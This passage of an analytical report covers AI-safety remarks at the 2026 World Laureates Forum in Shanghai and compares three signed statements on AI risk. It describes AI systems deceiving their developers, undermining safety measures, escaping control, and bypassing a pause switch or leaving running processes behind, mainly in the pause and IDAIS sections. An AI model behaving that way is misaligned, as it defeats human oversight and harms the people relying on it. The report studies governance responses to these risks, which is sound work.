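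Chen wanted the next generation of models to contain physical laws and logical rules, so that they would make no mistakes in critical settings. This could help a model that designs bridges. It would do much less to prevent misuse, since a working recipe for a dangerous pathogen also obeys the laws of physics. The rules also do not have to be inside the model. A statistical system can propose a mathematical proof and a separate program can check every line, which makes the result reliable even if the system that found it is not.

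He Jifeng, a professor at East China Normal University who has promoted "trustworthy AI" since 2017, said that AI must never be a black box and must be explainable, verifiable and traceable. He said developers should use formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about software, and alignment techniques during development instead of adding safety afterwards. He also warned that the damage from misuse grows as AI becomes more capable, according to 羊城派's *何积丰院士谈AI时代人才的三种能力* (2026).

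Of his three requirements, traceability is the easiest to meet, because a company can record which model did what and on whose instructions. Explainability is much harder. If Alon was right that nobody understands why a language model makes its decisions, a strict version of He's rule would ban the models discussed at the session. The reports do not mention any exchange between Alon and He on this point.

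Nesterov thought AI had to be governed, and suggested making communication between people and machines open to inspection. That would help an investigator learn what a user had asked for and what the machine had answered, but it would reveal less about a model that reasons without writing its reasoning down.

Kong Linghe of Shanghai Jiao Tong University gave the clearest practical example. Kong's team uses a language model to rewrite industrial software and has several AI agents compare each other's work. The team also uses differential testing, which runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and treats any difference in their outputs as a possible error. This method requires a trusted old program and covers only the inputs tried, but it gives "verifiable" a definite meaning, which few of the other remarks did.

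Discussion of robots covered privacy as well as errors. Gao Quanzhong, a robotics executive, said that several thousand consumer robots were being produced each month, but that homes were much harder for them to handle than factories. In a white paper released at the session, the organisations involved called for personal robots to respect boundaries, be more transparent, and remain controllable and accountable. Privacy violations, such as a robot filming a bedroom, are a smaller danger than human extinction, but regulators could write rules about them fairly soon.

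Eleven days after the session, the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* presented it mainly as a lesson about competition. In *可信能力将成为AI下一个“决胜点”*, 王 (2026) argued that trustworthiness would decide the next stage of the AI contest. 王 also interpreted Hellman's step-by-step approach to peace as support for adding guardrails gradually, instead of choosing between a free-for-all and a ban. That policy is reasonable, but the conclusion was the reporter's, and Hellman's own reported words were more urgent. The focus on competition also fits poorly with Alon's request that companies and countries stop racing.

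### Dirks on the ability to pause

Nicholas Dirks, the president of the New York Academy of Sciences, made the most direct proposal about control, though he is not a laureate and spoke outside the AI session. He co-chaired a conference on AI in engineering that Tongji University held as part of the forum. According to 江's *同济大学联合顶科论坛主办两场重要学术活动* (2026), he said that technology was changing faster than people could think carefully about it, and that designers should build oversight and an "ability to pause" into systems from the start.

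It makes sense to do this early, because a factory that has handed its scheduling, purchasing and maintenance to one AI system may be unable to stop the system without stopping production. Its managers will hesitate to use the switch even when they have good reason to. A pause is manageable if the factory has kept a manual procedure and practises it.

What counts as a safe pause also depends on the machine. A train can brake and stand still, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so it needs a simpler system that can take over. A software agent may have started other programs that keep running after it stops. A pause protects people only if somebody notices the problem in time and has the authority to act, and if the system does not bypass the switch. Dirks's reported remarks do not address these problems, though he did name something that an engineer could build and an inspector could test.

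At the same conference, Zheng Qinghua, Tongji University's Communist Party secretary, described AI in engineering as an engine of economic growth, and the university released a white paper on the field.

### AI as a help to research

Zheng's remarks were closer to the general mood of the 2026 forum. Guangming Daily's *2026世界顶尖科学家论坛举办* (2026) did not list AI safety among the forum's four main themes, which were AI-assisted collaborative research, turning discoveries into economic value, open international cooperation, and training young scientists.

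Ingrid Daubechies, a mathematician who won the foundation's 2026 prize in computer science or mathematics, expected AI to help people concentrate on entirely new ideas and "finding truly new directions". China Daily's *WLF meet ends with new science body plan* (2026) quoted her and also reported a survey of Chinese doctoral students by the publisher Elsevier and other institutions. More than 83 percent of the respondents, whose fields included medicine, engineering and physics, believed AI would become a significant force in producing new knowledge within two to three years. The students wanted AI to help them choose research topics and develop theories, as well as search the literature.

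Daubechies's hope depends on a division of labour in which machines do the routine work and people have the ideas. Alon and Nesterov seemed to assume a similar division. Alon said that AI was already strong at solving mathematical problems but basically used existing methods. Nesterov compared it to someone who can quickly assemble a million-piece jigsaw but cannot imagine a missing piece. These remarks don't set a firm limit on what AI can discover, because a new combination of known methods can solve an old problem. The students were already asking for AI's help with the ideas, which Daubechies wanted to leave to people.

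He Jifeng said the point of learning the basics is now to judge what AI produces, and he recommended exercises in which a teacher plants faults in a system for students to find. Alon said Princeton had brought back classroom tests in every course that year because take-home exams had become impossible. Liu Shaoying, a software engineer at East China Normal University, asks students who insist on letting AI write their papers to come to his office, read the text aloud and justify the wording sentence by sentence.

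## Joint statements by the forum, and those its laureates signed elsewhere

A joint statement is a published text that named people sign or that a meeting formally adopts. Speeches and newspaper summaries of what "scientists" agreed don't count, because they don't commit a group to a position. The World Laureates Forum and the World Laureates Association have no known joint statement on AI risk. At least two forum speakers, Andrew Yao and David Gross, have signed such statements outside the forum, and Yao signed one of his in Shanghai.

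### What the forum and the association have issued

In its early years the forum mostly produced building projects and agreements. At the first meeting, in 2018, the organisers launched a "science community" in Lingang that was to bring laureates' inventions to the Chinese market, according to 科技导报. *Xinmin Evening News* (2020) reported that the community would cover 2.5 square kilometres, that the association had a cooperation agreement with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and that a new edition of a list of 125 scientific questions was due in 2021.

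Laureates sometimes agreed on general points. Michael Levitt reported an agreement on basic research and collaboration at the close of the 2018 forum. China Daily (2021) reported what "the top scientists agreed" at a forum in which 131 prize winners took part in person or online. No signed text is known for either agreement.

The initiative planned for the AI session of October 2024 was more ambitious, but 郜 named its recipient only as "the international community". No published text has turned up in Chinese or English, nor has any sign that a particular body received one. The organisers may have sent it privately, but it probably got no further than the roundtable's general calls for regulation. Organisers who wanted to influence other countries had good reason to publicise a finished text, most obviously in their closing press release.

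The theme of the association's Dubai summit in February 2026 included "Scientific Consensus", according to Xinhua's *World laureates summit in Dubai focuses on global challenges* (2026), but no consensus text is known from that meeting either. Roger Kornberg announced the OPENSCI Initiative there, a platform that World Governments Summit's *OPENSCI launches at World Laureates Summit to redesign science funding, rewards* (2026) describes. It is supposed to fund research in stages as scientists reach milestones, keep a permanent record of who contributed which ideas and data, and reward contributors with digital tokens. It is also supposed to give scientists AI agents that search the literature and solve problems on their own.

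The announcement has nothing about the risks of such agents. This is a gap, because an agent that helps a biologist plan an experiment might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. A platform like this would need a way to check who its users are.

### The proposed World Laureates Organization

On 1 November 2026, the last day of that year's forum, the World Laureates Foundation proposed creating the World Laureates Organization. Efim Zelmanov, a Russian-American mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1994, presented the initiative and asked scientists around the world to join. China Daily reported that its aims included cross-border research, reciprocal research visits and more opportunities for young people, from high school students to laboratory researchers. Zelmanov said the organisation would not replace existing international bodies or "pursue size for its own sake". Wu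 Xiaohua, the foundation's chairman, wanted it to launch large international science projects and help turn discoveries into products.

The reported summary does not mention AI risk, though the initiative itself might, since no full text has turned up. The closest reported point is a commitment to make human wellbeing the ultimate measure of scientific breakthroughs. By that measure, an AI model that finds new antibiotics is better than one that designs new toxins, but the same model may be able to do both, and its developers have to decide whether to release it before they know how people will use it. The commitment would help with that decision only if somebody also settled which tests the model must pass and who could stop the release.

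The initiative also seems to be more the foundation's work than the laureates'. The forum brought together 33 prize winners, but there is no report that they signed the text or voted on it. The organisers had announced the plan before the opening, so at least the idea did not come from the three days of discussion.

It is not clear how the new body would relate to the association. In February the association had made Dubai a "strategic base" for scientific cooperation and developing talent, according to the World Governments Summit's *World Laureates Association expands global scientific presence through strategic Dubai base* (2026). Both are also among the main aims of the foundation's proposal. If the two organisations go ahead separately, it will be harder to say which could issue a statement on behalf of the laureates.

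### Three signed statements on AI risk

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), Chinese and Western scientists draft and sign statements on AI risk. Yao convened the first in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, according to IDAIS. The fourth took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, and the Chinese news site Huanqiu named Yao, Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. Yao also signed the statement from the fifth, held in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

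The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on AI and nuclear war adopted the third text, the *Rome Declaration* (2026), at the end of its meeting of 14 to 16 July 2026, held mostly at the Vatican's estate in Castel Gandolfo.

| | IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | IDAIS London, April 2026 | Rome Declaration, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk | AI systems that deceive their developers and escape human control | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by groups or individuals using AI | AI in nuclear command systems, and an AI race between nuclear powers |
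| Main requests | Safety tests and monitoring; verifiable "red lines"; systems designed to be safe from the start | Tests and delayed release for the most capable systems; identity checks on users; mandatory screening of orders for DNA | A treaty on AI in nuclear command; limits on self-improving AI; the means for a coordinated slowdown |
| Addressees | Governments and researchers worldwide | Governments, above all those of the US and China; AI developers | Governments, AI developers and international organisations |
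| Signatory who has spoken at the Shanghai forum | Yao | Yao | Gross |

The signatories in Shanghai argued that some existing AI systems are already able and inclined to undermine their developers' safety measures. They inferred that systems more intelligent than people might escape control. The inference is reasonable but goes well beyond the evidence, because a model that cheats in a test may still be easy to switch off. The argument for acting early is that red lines take years to negotiate. Participants in an earlier IDAIS meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, had proposed red lines under which no system should copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators. The Shanghai statement added that an international body should coordinate the standards and the checking.

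Red lines do not appear in the known account of Yao's forum speech, which he gave in the same city three months later.

The London statement is more detailed. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in full. The signatories predicted that, within a year, people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage. They wanted governments and developers to agree on a threshold for hacking ability. Companies would have to test any model above it before release and delay the release if necessary. The signatories wanted these rules in a legal agreement because they thought voluntary promises were not enough. In the meantime, trusted defenders would get early access to the model so that they could repair the weaknesses it found.

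This is much closer to an enforceable rule than the proposals reported from the forum's 2024 session, because it contains a duty (to test and, if necessary, wait) and a trigger for that duty. The signatories left the most contentious part, the exact threshold, for governments and developers to negotiate. They also wanted each leading AI country to build its own capacity to evaluate models, which would at least let someone other than the developer test them.

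Yao signed the statement six months after his speech at the forum, and on biology it goes further than his general call there for stronger biosecurity rules. The signatories asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. They also wanted developers to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They accepted that this would only slow the spread of such knowledge.

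Open-weight models matter here because a company cannot recall a dangerous one after release. At the association's Dubai summit two months earlier, Christopher Pissarides had discussed China's open-source models only as a success, citing their growing number of downloads, as Cui reported. Both views can be right, because the lack of control over who runs these models makes them useful to many people and also prevents a recall.

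### The Rome Declaration

Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* reports that more than 200 people took part in the Rome assembly, including about 30 Nobel laureates and prize-winning organisations and 20 leading figures in AI, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their main fear was that AI in nuclear systems would leave people too little time to think in a crisis, or would make the decision for them. They also feared cyberattacks, false information, job losses and the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies.

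The declaration calls for a treaty that would prohibit only the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch. This is weaker than the treaty Mares described in *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'*, which would ban AI from nuclear launch systems. The participants also wrote that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. But under the treaty they asked for, a government could use AI to detect incoming missiles and argue that this was not reckless, even though a false alarm might leave its president only minutes to decide.

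The limit on self-improving AI has a similar gap. The participants opposed "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, unless people can monitor the process and stop it. A company could keep one engineer to approve each new version and say the process was not fully automated. The limit is still more specific than anything reported on the subject from the Shanghai forum that autumn.

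The participants asked governments and companies to "enable" a coordinated AI slowdown by setting up ways to verify and evaluate what developers are doing. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Setting up these checks first makes sense, because rivals won't risk slowing down without them.

The demands had become stronger in a year. In July 2025, a group that included 13 Nobel laureates and 40 nuclear experts had issued a declaration in Chicago on preventing nuclear war, UChicago News reported. In it, the group asked for more dialogue between states about the scientific, legal and military implications of AI, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026).

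### Who signed

The overlap between IDAIS signatories and the forum appears small. IDAIS lists 47 people who have signed at least one of its statements, although its list is incomplete for the Shanghai statement. Yao is the only one of them whose remarks on AI at the forum are on record.

No full list of signatories to the Rome text is known. British Pugwash published the text online and invited readers to add their names. The Elders, a group of senior public figures, reproduced it as *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) and reported that two of their members, the Nobel Peace Prize winners Juan Manuel Santos and Denis Mukwege, had signed.

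Gross is the one known link, although he is not reported to have named AI as a threat in his Shanghai keynote. After signing the declaration in Rome, he told reporters that young people would be "marching in the streets" again if they knew of the current danger. He had also discussed nuclear weapons at the association's Dubai summit, on a panel with Martin Hellman and the physicist Brian Schmidt, according to Pugwash (2026), an organisation of scientists that works against nuclear weapons. Its secretary general, Karen Hallberg, gave the talk before the panel, and she and Schmidt were also in Rome five months later. Hellman is not reported to have gone, though his warnings in Shanghai that October were similar in spirit to the declaration.

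### Why some meetings produce a text

The organisers of a drafting meeting choose the subject, then invite people who know about it or have the standing to be heard. According to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), the participants in Rome spent two days in expert panels and working groups, and Mares reported that these meetings were closed to the public. Privacy makes it easier to compromise on wording or admit a doubt. The organisers had also written material for the conference. Clarke quoted a sentence from it about the "equally dangerous AI race", and the same sentence is in the final declaration.

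This method produces a precise proposal signed by well-known people. In a few years, anyone will be able to check whether governments have made DNA screening mandatory, and a minister who rejects the idea will have to answer that proposal.

Agreement among scientists at a meeting on AI risk is poor evidence of what scientists in general believe, because those who think the danger is exaggerated are less likely to be invited or to accept. Words such as "reckless" in a joint statement can also hide disagreements among the people who sign it.

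A broad forum chooses its laureates for their prizes, so most of them have no special knowledge of AI. A chemist might reasonably refuse to sign a statement setting a threshold for AI hacking ability, and a text that every laureate could accept would probably be very general. But the forum reaches people who would never attend a meeting on AI safety, including company heads, teenagers and biologists who may soon use AI agents in their own laboratories. Speakers can also disagree in public without having to agree on a shared text. At one session, Noga Alon asked companies to stop racing, while Chen Yunji looked forward to faster progress.

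Public hosts also make a joint statement harder to agree, because readers might take a text adopted at an event run by a Party-led body as Chinese policy. Officials would therefore want to approve the wording, and some foreign laureates would then hesitate to sign. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, co-hosted the 2025 IDAIS meeting in Shanghai. The scientists invited there to produce a statement agreed a frank text on loss of control and afterwards presented it to senior Chinese officials.

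A forum could combine the two by having a small group of specialists work for several days on a draft addressed to a named recipient, and letting other laureates sign it. The 2024 session lasted one morning, whereas the London statement took a three-day meeting, and the four scientists who founded that series had worked together on such texts since 2023.
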